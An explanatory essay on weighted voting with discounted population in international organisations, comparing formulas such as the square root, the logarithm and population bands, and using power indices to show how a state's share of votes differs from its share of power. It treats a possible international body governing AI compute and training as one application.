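# Weighted voting with discounted population in international organisations, and its use in a body governing AI compute and training

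## How states vote together, and ways to discount population

Under weighted voting with discounted population, a state's votes rise with its population, but more slowly than the population does. A country with a hundred times as many people as its neighbour gets more votes, but fewer than a hundred times as many. The European Union uses rules of this kind, and reformers of the United Nations have drawn up others since the 1950s. The founders of an international AI body would also have to divide votes among states of very different sizes if they gave it authority over compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) and frontier training (training runs intended to match or surpass the most capable existing systems).

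Before the United Nations was founded, Sohn (1944), in *Weighting of Votes in an International Assembly*, observed that earlier international organisations rested on equal representation and unanimity. The United States then had 131 million people and Luxembourg 300,000, yet each appointed four delegates to the conferences of the International Labour Organization. Where an assembly required unanimity, either country could block a decision. Disputes over this equality grew as governments set up more organisations and gave them more to do. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe the usual dispute, in which rich states ask for more power because they pay more, and poor states answer that all sovereign states are equal. Population is a third basis for claiming power, and it suits neither side entirely, since some of the most populous countries are poor and many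 of the richest have small populations.

### Votes, quotas and vetoes

A voting rule for states sets each member's voting weight, which is the number or share of votes it may cast, and the quota, which is the share of total weight a proposal needs to pass. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also uses "quota" for a member's financial subscription, so "IMF quota" is a clearer name for the subscription. Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the outcome, and it can differ greatly from the member's weight.

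The simplest rule is one state, one vote, which Article 18 of the UN Charter sets for the General Assembly. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as the budget or the admission of new members, need two-thirds of those present and voting. *The General Assembly*, a book chapter that argues for weighted voting at the UN, points out that Nauru, with about 13,000 people, has the same vote as China, whose population is over 106,000 times as large. It also notes that the 129 members that contribute least to the UN budget together pay 1.633 per cent of it, yet are enough for a two-thirds majority. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, which the chapter attributes to the voting rule, arguing that states will not give an assembly binding powers unless votes bear some relation to size.

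Unanimity sets the quota at 100 per cent, which gives every member a veto. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, give the example of NATO, which decides by consensus, during the Libyan war of 2011. France wanted the political direction of the air campaign to stay outside NATO, Turkey wanted NATO to take full control, and Turkey alone was able to block the alliance's operational planning. Under unanimity, no member can be bound by a policy it opposed, so states join readily and tend to comply with what they have agreed. However, members decide slowly and tend towards proposals weak enough for the most reluctant member to accept.

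A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. The World Trade Organization requires two-thirds to admit a member and three-quarters to waive an obligation. A higher quota makes decisions harder to reach but reduces the danger that a majority will exploit everyone else. Forethought, a research group concerned with advanced AI, describes this trade-off in its informal literature review *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), drawing on the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes.

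A founding treaty can also give a veto only to named states. A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. In the UN's first fifty years, the permanent members cast 285 vetoes, 211 of them by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia).

Weighted voting can give a member or group a veto even if no clause grants one. A blocking minority is a group large enough to stop a proposal but too small to pass one. If the quota is 85 per cent, any member or group with more than 15 per cent of the weight can block a proposal. The IMF sets an 85 per cent quota for amending its founding agreement, and the United States is the only member with enough votes to block an amendment alone. The IMF also gives every member an equal number of basic votes before adding the weighted ones.

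A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote, most proposals need the support of 55 per cent of the states, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the Union's people. This prevents either a few populous states or many small ones from passing a proposal alone. Founders who cannot agree on one set of weights can settle on a double majority because each side gets the count it prefers, but the second count adds ways to block a proposal. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, has more requirements. A substantive decision generally needs two-thirds overall and a majority in each of several chambers of states with shared interests. Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, calls the variety of voting rules "bewildering" and says the European Union's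 rules defy any simple description.

Almost every international organisation has official voting rules, as Payton (2010) notes, but many decide by consensus. The rules still matter, because a member that knows it would lose a vote has little reason to force one. Blake and Payton cite the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides mostly by consensus but where loan proposals have been withdrawn because they lacked the votes to pass. On the IMF's board, consensus similarly means that directors with enough votes to win already agree.

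### What states have chosen since 1944

In Forethought's account, early international organisations required unanimity, on the theory that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to use majority votes because their work was narrow and experts staffed them. After the First World War, organisations that regulated trade in a single commodity adopted weighted votes, for which exports and imports were an obvious measure. The IMF and the World Bank also adopted weighted votes at the end of the Second World War, while most of the UN system used majority votes.

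Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 organisations that states created between 1944 and 2005. About 45 per cent chose majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent chose unanimity and 20 per cent chose weighted votes. They recorded one rule for each organisation, the one its supreme body uses for ordinary substantive decisions, so the data leave out any rules it uses for other purposes. The 266 are about 80 per cent of the organisations that qualified. Information was easier to find on economic organisations and those with a major power among their founders, which are also the most likely to weight votes, so the true share of weighted voting may be somewhat below 20 per cent.

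In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability that an organisation uses weighted voting by 76 percentage points. Being a commodity organisation raises it by 30 points, and having a major power among the founders raises it by 8. Outside those cases, the predicted probability stays between about 2 and 7 per cent, whatever the number of members. Being a security organisation raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points, and small organisations are also more likely to adopt it. An organisation with five founders has roughly an even chance of doing so, and one with more than forty has almost none. Blake and Payton interpret this pattern as the result of bargaining. A development bank cannot lend without rich members, so rich states can ask for more votes as a condition of joining, and the others concede.

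In Blake and Payton's account, states use weighted votes to secure the participation of members they cannot do without. Weighted voting also reduces compliance somewhat, because a state with few votes has little reason to carry out decisions it opposed and could not influence. No voting rule in the study does well on all four aims considered: control over outcomes, the membership of the states that matter, compliance, and quick response to members' demands.

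The figure of 20 per cent is little guide to how often votes depend on population, because much of the weighted voting in the data comes from banks, which weight votes by capital, and commodity organisations, which weight them by trade. The European Union is the main international body that uses population in its voting, and the other detailed designs are mostly proposals. New organisations have adopted weighted voting less often since the late 1970s, after developing countries began to campaign against it.

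### Between equal and proportional votes

Making votes proportional to population would give Nauru less weight than equal votes do, but it would concentrate votes in a few large states. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, in *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able ...*, estimates that strict proportionality would give China about 20 per cent of the seats and India about 17 per cent, while the 128 least populous states would share around 8 per cent. The campaign rejects the method for now on those grounds. On more recent population figures, for 2017, China and India would together hold 36.4 per cent, which is more than a third and so enough to block anything that needed a two-thirds majority.

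Population discounting falls between these extremes. The term has no settled technical definition, but two conditions capture the idea. Here v(N) is the number of votes held by a member with N people.

1. More people never means fewer votes: v(N) does not fall as N grows.
2. Votes per person fall as population grows: v(N)/N gets smaller as N grows.

The European Union's legal term for this idea is degressive proportionality. Larger members get at least as many votes as smaller ones, but fewer per inhabitant. Strictly proportional voting fails the second condition because votes per person stay constant. One state, one vote technically meets both, since every member has the same number of votes and larger members therefore have fewer per person. A useful definition of discounting must therefore also require votes to rise with population over at least part of the range.

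The conditions exclude very little. Many curves lie between equal votes for every state and votes proportional to population, so two designers who accept the principle can still choose very different voting weights.

### The main formulas

The most flexible rule is a power of population:

v(N) = N^a, with a between 0 and 1.

If one member has R times the population of another, it has R^a times the votes. All members therefore have equal votes at a = 0, and votes are proportional to population at a = 1. An exponent close to 1 hardly compresses the differences. For example, the IMF applies a compression factor of 0.95 in its quota formula, though that formula uses economic measures instead of population.

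The square root rule is the case a = ½:

v(N) = √N.

Under a square-root rule, a member with four times the people gets twice the votes, and one with a hundred times the people gets ten times the votes. The theoretical argument for this rule is about the influence of citizens who vote through a national delegate. That argument concerns voting power, and setting weights by square root only approximates it. Bargaining can also produce weights close to the square root without any theory. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* gives figures for the EU Council under its earlier, negotiated weights. Germany had 15.9 per cent of the population and about 8.2 per cent of the votes, Malta had 0.1 per cent of the population and 0.9 per cent of the votes, and the weights as a whole followed a square root very roughly.

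A logarithm compresses much harder:

v(N) = log N.

With a base-10 logarithm, every tenfold increase in population adds one vote, whether the increase is from one million to ten million or from 100 million to a billion. The ratio between two members' votes depends on the unit in which officials count people, though not on the base of the logarithm. If people are counted individually, a member with 1,400 million people has about 1.5 times the votes of a member with 1.4 million. If they are counted in thousands, the ratio is nearly 2, and if they are counted in millions, it is above 21. Counting in millions would also give a state of exactly one million people no votes and smaller states a negative number. Power rules avoid this problem because the unit cancels when one member's votes are divided by another's. A treaty that adopted a logarithm would need to specify the unit in its text.

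The fourth rule gives each member a fixed base and adds a proportional part:

v(N) = b + cN.

Here b is the number of basic votes and c the number of votes per inhabitant. The US Electoral College works this way, giving every state two votes plus a number based on its population. California has 11.9 per cent of the population and 10.2 per cent of the votes, and Wyoming has 0.2 per cent of the population and 0.6 per cent of the votes. In *Revitalizing the United Nations*, Schwartzberg (2004) included a fixed base in a broader formula for the General Assembly. A state's share of the votes would be the average of its shares of world population, the UN budget and the membership. The membership share was 1/191 for every state at the time, so each would have started with about 0.17 per cent of the votes regardless of population. The 158 states that stood to lose influence would still have held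 38 per cent of the votes together.

*The General Assembly* prefers an updated version of Schwartzberg's formula to a rule based on population alone, but objects that the equal share of votes it gives each state rewards countries for splitting up. Czechoslovakia doubled its voting power in the Assembly in 1993 by becoming two countries. The objection also applies to formulas that use the square root or logarithm of population, because two halves of a state would together have more votes than the whole. For the same reason, states that merge into a bloc lose votes.

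### Clark and Sohn's bands

The last rule sorts states into population bands instead of using a smooth curve. It gives every state in a band the same number of votes and caps the number any state can have. The best-known example is the plan by Grenville Clark, an American lawyer, and Louis Sohn, who had taken up the subject in 1944. Their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, presented it as a set of amendments to the UN Charter. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta describes it as a minimalist plan of world government, confined to abolishing war. It would abolish the Security Council and its veto, and give an elected General Assembly primary responsibility for peace and security. Clark and Sohn could hardly keep one state, one vote in an assembly with that much authority.

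Clark and Sohn first set out some principles for representation in the assembly. Every nation should have some representation, however small the nation. The most populous nations should face a reasonable upper limit. The assembly should not grow too large to work, and representation should depend only on population. Clark and Sohn considered other measures but thought these would introduce "uncertain and invidious distinctions". Data on national income were also poor at the time, especially for developing countries.

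Clark and Sohn's proposed assembly had 568 seats. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States received 30 each, or 5.3 per cent of the total. The twelve largest nations had 240 seats in all, which left 120 for the eight after the top four, or 15 each. The other 87 nations shared 311 seats, in bands that gave fewer seats to smaller nations. The remaining 17 seats may have been meant for the nearly 100 million people still living in colonies and trust territories, whom Clark and Sohn wanted to represent.

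Clark and Sohn's plan discounted population steeply. The twelve largest nations had 2,186 million people in 1960, about 71 per cent of the population of all 99 member states, but would have held 42 per cent of the seats, or one for every 9.1 million people. The 87 smaller nations had 891 million people and would have held one seat for every 2.9 million. Clark and Sohn did not claim to have found the right numbers. *World Parliamentary Assembly*, another chapter on UN reform, quotes them as writing, "We hold no dogmatic views on this difficult subject". But they insisted on some radical and equitable change from equal representation, as the basis for giving the Assembly limited powers to legislate.

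An update in *The General Assembly* applies the scheme to today's 193 members. A state with more than 300 million people gets 5.277 per cent of the votes. The share halves to 2.639 per cent below 300 million, halves again to 1.319 per cent below 160 million, and again to 0.660 per cent below 70 million. It then falls in smaller steps, at 40, 20 and 10 million, to 0.264 per cent for countries with one to ten million people.

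Bands are easy to explain, and small census errors do not matter to most states. But a state near a threshold could double its votes by counting a few more inhabitants. Bands also break the second condition of discounting at the boundaries between them. In the updated scheme, Russia has 1.93 per cent of the world's people and 1.319 per cent of the votes, while Pakistan has 2.63 per cent of the people and 2.639 per cent of the votes. Pakistan is larger, yet it has nearly 50 per cent more votes per person. A banded rule therefore discounts population in its general shape, but is a discount in the strict sense only within each band.

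### Four members under seven rules

The table compares four imaginary members with populations of 1,400 million, 140 million, 14 million and 1.4 million. The largest has about as many people as India or China. Each row sets the smallest member's votes at 1 and shows the others as multiples. The fixed-base row assumes one basic vote plus one vote for every ten million people, and the bands are those of the updated Clark and Sohn scheme.

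| Rule | Formula | 1,400 million | 140 million | 14 million | 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm of population | log₁₀ N | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Bands with a ceiling | by threshold | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Square root | √N | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Fixed base plus proportional part | 1 + N/10 million | 124 | 13 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power 0.95 | N^0.95 | 708 | 79 | 8.9 | 1 |
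| Proportional | N | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Every row from the logarithm down to the power 0.95 discounts population, and a delegate could defend any of them as a compromise between equality and proportionality. Yet a population ratio of 1,000 to 1 becomes 708 to 1 under the power 0.95 and 1.5 to 1 under the logarithm. Agreeing to discount population therefore leaves nearly the whole dispute open. In an assembly of these four members alone, the largest would hold 90 per cent of the votes under strict proportionality, 69 per cent under the square root and 30 per cent under the logarithm. The range is wider for real populations. The ratio of China's votes to Nauru's would be 2.2 to 1 under the logarithm, roughly 330 to 1 under the square root and about 60,000 to 1 under the power 0.95.

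The formulas also narrow the gaps between members at different points on the population scale. A power rule compresses evenly along the whole scale. Under the square root, each tenfold increase in population multiplies votes by 3.2. A fixed base mainly narrows the gaps among the smallest members. In the table, it reduces the ratio between the two smallest from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1, but leaves the two largest at more than 9 to 1, close to their true proportion. A ceiling narrows the gaps among the largest members. Under the updated Clark and Sohn bands, the United States and India have the same votes, although India has about four times as many people. A small state worried about having too little influence would do well to ask for a fixed base, while a middle-sized state worried about the power of two or three very large members would gain more from a ceiling.

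Negotiators can also start by agreeing on the greatest ratio of votes they will accept between the largest member and the smallest, and then solve for the exponent. The exponent is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of the population ratio. If the population ratio is 1,000 to 1 and the parties will accept a vote ratio of 100 to 1, the exponent is two-thirds, and the four members in the table would have votes in the proportions 100, 21.5, 4.6 and 1.

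## Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Agreeing on how many votes each member gets does not settle how much influence each will have. Suppose that three members hold 47, 43 and 10 votes and decide by simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The smallest member therefore has as many ways to form a majority as the largest, as Maaser and Napel observe in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, and all three have equal power. If four votes move from the second member to the first, the first has 51 and decides everything, so the other two have no power.

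A member can also gain votes but lose power. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) describes a model parliament of 100 seats in which party A has 42, B has 24, C has 20 and D has 14. A needs one partner for a majority, and the other three can outvote A only by voting together, so every party can affect the result. B then breaks up, with half its members joining A and the rest dividing equally between C and D. C grows from 20 seats to 26 but can no longer affect any vote, because A now has a majority with 54.

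### Luxembourg from 1958 to 1972

The best-known real case is the first Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of today's EU Council. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of its population, which seemed to favour it.

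Luxembourg's vote could never change a result under this rule. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so any combination of them had an even total. Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four combinations in which every member's votes were needed to pass a proposal, none of which includes Luxembourg: the three large states together, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

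The rule was stricter for proposals that did not come from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Felsenthal and Machover note that these also needed the support of two-thirds of the member states, or four of the six. The three large states had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* set a similar condition for some decisions about coal and steel, requiring 12 votes from at least four members. Even with this condition, Luxembourg's vote was decisive in only one of the 32 ways the other five could vote.

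Luxembourg received a second vote when the Community enlarged in 1973. In 1981 it had two votes while Denmark and Ireland had three each, yet all three had the same power, because swapping their weights would not have changed the result of any vote. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, attribute the changes in Luxembourg's power mostly to blunders in allocating weights.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf index

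Lionel Penrose, an English psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed a way to measure this kind of power in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. His work attracted little notice, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed much the same idea independently in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf index counts how often a member's vote is decisive, treating every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. In a body of n members, the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and the index is

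ψ = (combinations of the others' votes in which the member is decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For Belgium in the 1958 Council, the calculation has four steps.

1. The other five members can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways.
2. Belgium has two votes and the quota is 12, so Belgium is decisive when the others' yes votes total 10 or 11.
3. The total is 10 when two of the three large states and the Netherlands vote yes, which can happen in three ways. It is 11 when Luxembourg joins them, which gives three more.
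4. Belgium is therefore decisive in 6 of the 32 cases, and its index is 6/32, or 0.1875.

Germany has four votes, so it is decisive when the other members' yes votes total 8 to 11, which happens in 10 cases. A member's share of the power is its index divided by the sum of all members' indices.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive cases, of 32 | Index | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
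| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 0.3125 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 0.1875 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Penrose instead began by asking how often a member ends up on the winning side. If every state votes at random, Germany gets its way in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. Luxembourg gets its way in 32, although it has no influence, because a powerless member still agrees with the result half the time. Penrose therefore doubled the success rate and subtracted one to remove the effect of chance. For Germany this gives 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 0.3125, the same figure as counting decisive votes.

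The index and the share measure different things. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, every existing member's index fell, but Ireland's fell less than most and its share of power rose. Luxembourg's index rose at the enlargements of 1973, 1981 and 1995, although its share of the votes fell each time. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) traces the study of this paradox to work that Brams and Affuso began in 1976.

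### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. Members can join a coalition one at a time in many different orders, and in each order one member brings the coalition's votes up to the quota. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member does so. The members' indices add up to one.

Penrose and Banzhaf measured a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik's index instead estimates the share of a fixed prize that each member can expect. It draws on the theory of bargaining games, in which the winners divide the prize.

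For the 1958 Council the two methods nearly agree. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each large state 23.3 per cent, Belgium and the Netherlands 15 per cent each, and Luxembourg nothing. The methods differ more in a body where A has two votes, B and C have one each, and the quota is three. A is decisive in three of the four ways B and C can vote, while B and C are each decisive in one of the four ways the other two members can vote. The Penrose–Banzhaf shares are therefore 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The members can join in six orders, and A completes the majority in the four where it does not come first, so the Shapley–Shubik index is about 67 per cent for A and 17 per cent each for B and C.

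The two indices also respond differently to a change in the voting rule. Suppose three members have one vote each. Under simple majority, each is decisive when the other two disagree, which is half the time. Under unanimity, each is decisive only when both others vote yes, which is a quarter of the time. The Penrose–Banzhaf index falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but the Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 in both cases. In *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover count this as one of the Shapley–Shubik index's failings, because requiring unanimity plainly changes how much power a member has.

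The Penrose–Banzhaf assumption fits most international bodies better than the Shapley–Shubik one. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that a collective decision usually has consequences that the winners cannot divide among themselves. A regulation or a sanction, for example, also affects the states that voted against it. The Shapley–Shubik index suits bodies that hand out something divisible, such as contracts or posts, to the members of the winning side.

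### How the quota changes power

A change in the quota can redistribute power even if every member keeps the same number of votes. The next table applies six quotas to the 1958 weights. The last three columns give the number of cases, out of 32, in which each state is decisive.

| Quota, of 17 votes | Combinations that pass, of 64 | Germany | Belgium | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 32 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
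| 11 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 13 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Luxembourg had no power with a quota of 12 or 14, but with 11 or 13 it would have had as much as Belgium, which had twice its votes. Such jumps are typical of small bodies, where few vote totals are possible. In a body with many members and varied weights, changing the quota by one vote matters much less.

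A quota of 17 votes requires unanimity, so all six members have equal power regardless of their weights. A very high quota therefore cancels the effect of the weighting, and the IMF's 85 per cent threshold also brings members' power closer to equal.

The quota also determines what kind of power members have. Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. At the actual quota of 12, Germany could defeat 10 of the 14 passing combinations by changing its vote to no, but could make only 10 of the 50 failing ones pass by changing to yes. At a quota of 9 the two powers are equal, because Germany could change the result in 14 of the 32 passing combinations and 14 of the 32 failing ones. Under unanimity it could defeat the only passing combination, but could make just one of the 63 failing ones pass. Governments tend to care more about blocking, so they have a reason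 to ask for high quotas, even though these reduce how often a member's vote is decisive.

Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, examined the same effect in a planned EU Council of 27 members. They set a target share of power for each state, proportional to the square root of its population, and calculated the weights needed to meet those targets at every quota from 51 to 99 per cent. Up to a quota of about 75 per cent, the weights hardly changed, and Germany needed roughly 10 per cent of the votes. From about 77 per cent, the weight Germany needed rose steeply towards 100 per cent, because a high quota makes members' power more equal and only an extreme weight could offset this.

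### The quota at which power matches weight

Leech and Machover adjusted the weights to fit the quota. Życzkowski and Słomczyński did the reverse: they gave each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population and looked for the quota at which power would match it. For an EU of 25 members they found that the match was almost exact at 62 per cent. In *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (2007), Słomczyński and Życzkowski derived an approximate formula for this quota:

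q = ½ × (1 + √(N₁ + N₂ + … + N_M) / (√N₁ + √N₂ + … + √N_M)).

M is the number of members, and N₁ to N_M are their populations. The numerator of the fraction is the square root of the total population, and the denominator is the sum of the square roots of the members' populations.

The derivation assumes that every member votes yes or no at random. The yes votes then average half the total weight, and if there are many members, the possible totals form a bell curve around that average. A member is decisive when the other members' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than its own weight. Its power is therefore the area under the curve in a band of that width just below the quota. Where the curve is nearly straight, a band twice as wide has about twice the area, so power is proportional to weight. The formula places the quota one standard deviation from the centre, where a bell curve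 is straightest.

The quota approaches one half as the number of members grows, because random yes and no votes cancel out more fully in a larger body and one standard deviation becomes a smaller share of the total vote. If all M members have the same population, the formula reduces to ½ × (1 + 1/√M), which gives 60 per cent for 25 members, 55 per cent for 100 and 53.6 per cent for 193. Unequal populations raise the quota. Using random populations, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006) found in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* that the average best quota fell from 66 per cent for 10 members to 61.4 per cent for 26.

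A treaty's drafters can avoid recalculating the quota whenever populations change by setting it at ½ + 1/√(πM), where M is the number of members. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) derives this quota as an average over random populations. At the quota given by the main formula, about 16 per cent of all possible combinations of members can pass a proposal, and this proportion does not decline as the body grows. These results apply to the Penrose–Banzhaf index, as the Shapley–Shubik index has no comparable best quota.

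The formula works only if no member is very large compared with the rest. It fails for the earlier example of four imaginary members, each with ten times the population of the next. Under square root weights, the largest has 69 per cent of the votes and the second has 22 per cent, and the formula gives a quota of 86 per cent. A proposal then passes if and only if the two largest both support it, so each has half the power and the other two have none. With any quota below 69 per cent, the largest would decide everything alone.

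Even in a suitable body, the quota does not have to match the formula exactly. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover 2007) reports that with 27 members, any quota between about 55 and 69 per cent keeps power close to the square root weights. Machover considers the formula's quota near ideal but advises supporters of square root voting, which Poland proposed for the EU Council in 2007, not to insist on that quota. Founders can therefore choose a quota within that range on other grounds, with little effect on the distribution of power.

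### Should an index ignore who agrees with whom?

Both indices leave out what states want. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that this makes them unfit for studying the EU. Power indices either ignore members' policy preferences or include them in ways that produce unstable results. They also leave out procedure, especially who controls the agenda. In the EU, the Commission drafts the proposals the Council votes on, and choosing the proposal can matter more than having a few extra votes.

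The objection is correct about actual influence. In the body with 47, 43 and 10 votes, each member has an index of 1/2. The smallest member never affects a result if the two larger members always agree, but it decides every vote if they always disagree. The voting rule and the index are the same in both cases.

Felsenthal and Machover defend the indices as a way to judge constitutions, while accepting that they do not describe the influence particular states currently have on particular issues. A voting rule usually outlasts the alliances that exist when states adopt it, so the people designing it should ask how much power the rule itself gives each member, regardless of which members currently agree. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same formal standing without making them equally successful.

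Leech and Machover illustrate the idea with a wager. Suppose you gain €1 million if a council passes a proposal and lose €1 million if it does not. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' views, and one member offers to sell you its vote. The most you should pay, in millions of euros, is that member's Penrose–Banzhaf index. In the 1958 Council, Germany's vote would have been worth up to €312,500, Belgium's €187,500 and Luxembourg's nothing.

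In their rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis argue that treating all possible situations as equally likely makes the answer depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. For example, in a body of three equal members that decides by simple majority, each member is decisive half the time if all eight combinations of votes are equally likely. If instead every number of yes votes from zero to three is equally likely, each is decisive a third of the time, which is the Shapley–Shubik figure.

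Felsenthal and Machover answer this kind of criticism by arguing that equal probabilities are safe when they apply to a finite list of distinct cases that cannot be divided further. The eight combinations meet this condition, but "one yes vote" does not, because it covers three of them. This is a good reason to prefer the Penrose–Banzhaf count when nothing else is known. Founders may know more, however, since some alliances last for decades.

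The defence is strongest for results that hold whatever states want. Under the main rule of 1958, Luxembourg's vote could not have changed the outcome however the other members voted, and a member with a veto can always block a decision. A positive index value is less reliable, because it averages over many possible voting alignments, some of which may never occur. Founders can rely on an index to identify members with no power and members with a veto, but should treat small differences between positive values with caution.

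Where alliances are likely to last, analysts can include them in the calculation using a method called a priori unions, which takes the groups as given before any vote. In Guillermo Owen's 1982 version, the partners of the member whose power is being measured can still vote either way, while every other alliance votes as a single unit. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* cites later methods that handle predefined groups in bodies with several majority requirements. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Felsenthal and Machover call for a unified approach to the two kinds of power that starts from the voting rule alone and adds information about alliances and preferences where it exists.

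The power of an alliance is not the sum of its members' indices. In the 1958 Council, the indices of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but if the three had always voted together, their bloc's index would have been 0.75.

An alliance also changes the power of states outside it. Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had voted as a bloc with five votes. A proposal would then have needed the support of at least three of the four voters, and any three would have been enough. The bloc, France, Germany and Italy would each have had an index of 0.375, so the three large states would have gained power from an alliance they had not joined. Luxembourg's power would have depended on how the bloc made its own decisions. If its partners had remained free to vote separately, as in Owen's version, Luxembourg would still have had no power. If the bloc had decided by internal majority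 vote, Luxembourg would have had the deciding vote whenever Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed, and its index would have risen from zero to 0.1875, the same as Belgium's.

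## The argument for the square root rule

Penrose's argument for the square root rule concerns two-tier voting, in which citizens first decide their country's position and the country's delegate then votes in a higher body. He proposed the rule for the UN General Assembly in 1946. According to Machover, Penrose hoped at the time that the UN would grow into a federal world government.

### From one citizen to the council

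The argument has four premises.

1. Citizens vote yes or no independently of one another, and each is equally likely to do either.
2. Each delegate votes the way the majority of the delegate's country voted.
3. A citizen's influence is the chance that the citizen's vote changes the council's decision.
4. A fair rule gives every citizen the same influence.

A citizen changes the council's decision only if their vote decides the national result and their delegate's vote decides the council's. If everyone votes at random, these two events are independent, so the citizen's influence is the product of the two probabilities. The probability that the delegate's vote is decisive is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Kurth (2008), in *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*, derives the probability that the citizen's vote is decisive.

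Suppose that a citizen has N fellow voters and that N is even. The others can vote in 2ᴺ equally likely ways. One more vote decides the result only if they tie, with N/2 votes on each side, so the probability is

P = N! / ((N/2)! × (N/2)! × 2ᴺ).

Stirling's approximation replaces each factorial n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves

P ≈ √(2/(πN)).

With four fellow voters, the exact probability is 6/16, or 0.375, and the approximation gives 0.399. The error is negligible for national electorates. Odd values of N give the same result.

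In a country of 1 million voters, a voter's chance of deciding a national vote is about 0.0008, or one in 1,250. In a country of 100 million, it is about 0.00008, or one in 12,500. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the chance. To give citizens of both countries the same influence, the larger country's delegate must be decisive ten times as often. In general, a voter's chance in a country of N voters is about √(2/(πN)), and a citizen's influence is that chance multiplied by the delegate's power. For influence to be equal across countries, the delegate's power must be proportional to √N.

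If power were instead proportional to population, the larger country's delegate would have a hundred times the power of the smaller one's, and each of its citizens would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the smaller country. If both delegates had equal votes, a citizen of the larger country would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the smaller one. Banzhaf used this reasoning in 1968 to argue that the US Electoral College favours voters in large states, even though small states have more electoral votes per person.

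The derivation also holds if citizens can abstain. Kurth gives each voter three equally likely options and finds that the probability of being decisive is about √(3/(πN)). This is 22 per cent higher than without abstention in every country, so the ratios between countries do not change.

### How close are large elections?

The assumption that citizens vote independently is the weakest premise, and it can be tested against election results. If it holds, √(2/(πN)) is also the average winning margin as a share of the votes cast. The margin would typically be about 800 votes in a country of 1 million voters, and about 8,000 votes, or 0.008 per cent, in a country of 100 million. Margins in national elections are hardly ever that small.

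Citizens must also be exactly as likely to vote yes as no. If each of a million voters independently votes yes with probability 0.51, the chance of a tie falls from one in 1,250 to about one in 10⁹⁰.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, fitted a power curve to show how winning margins, as a share of the vote, vary with the size of the electorate. If votes were independent, the exponent would be −0.5, and an electorate a hundred times larger would have margins a tenth as wide. An exponent of zero would mean that size makes no difference. For US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. They also examined elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. All the exponents were closer to zero than to −0.5, and an exponent of about −0.1 roughly fits the data overall.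 At that value, an electorate a hundred times larger has margins about 63 per cent as wide.

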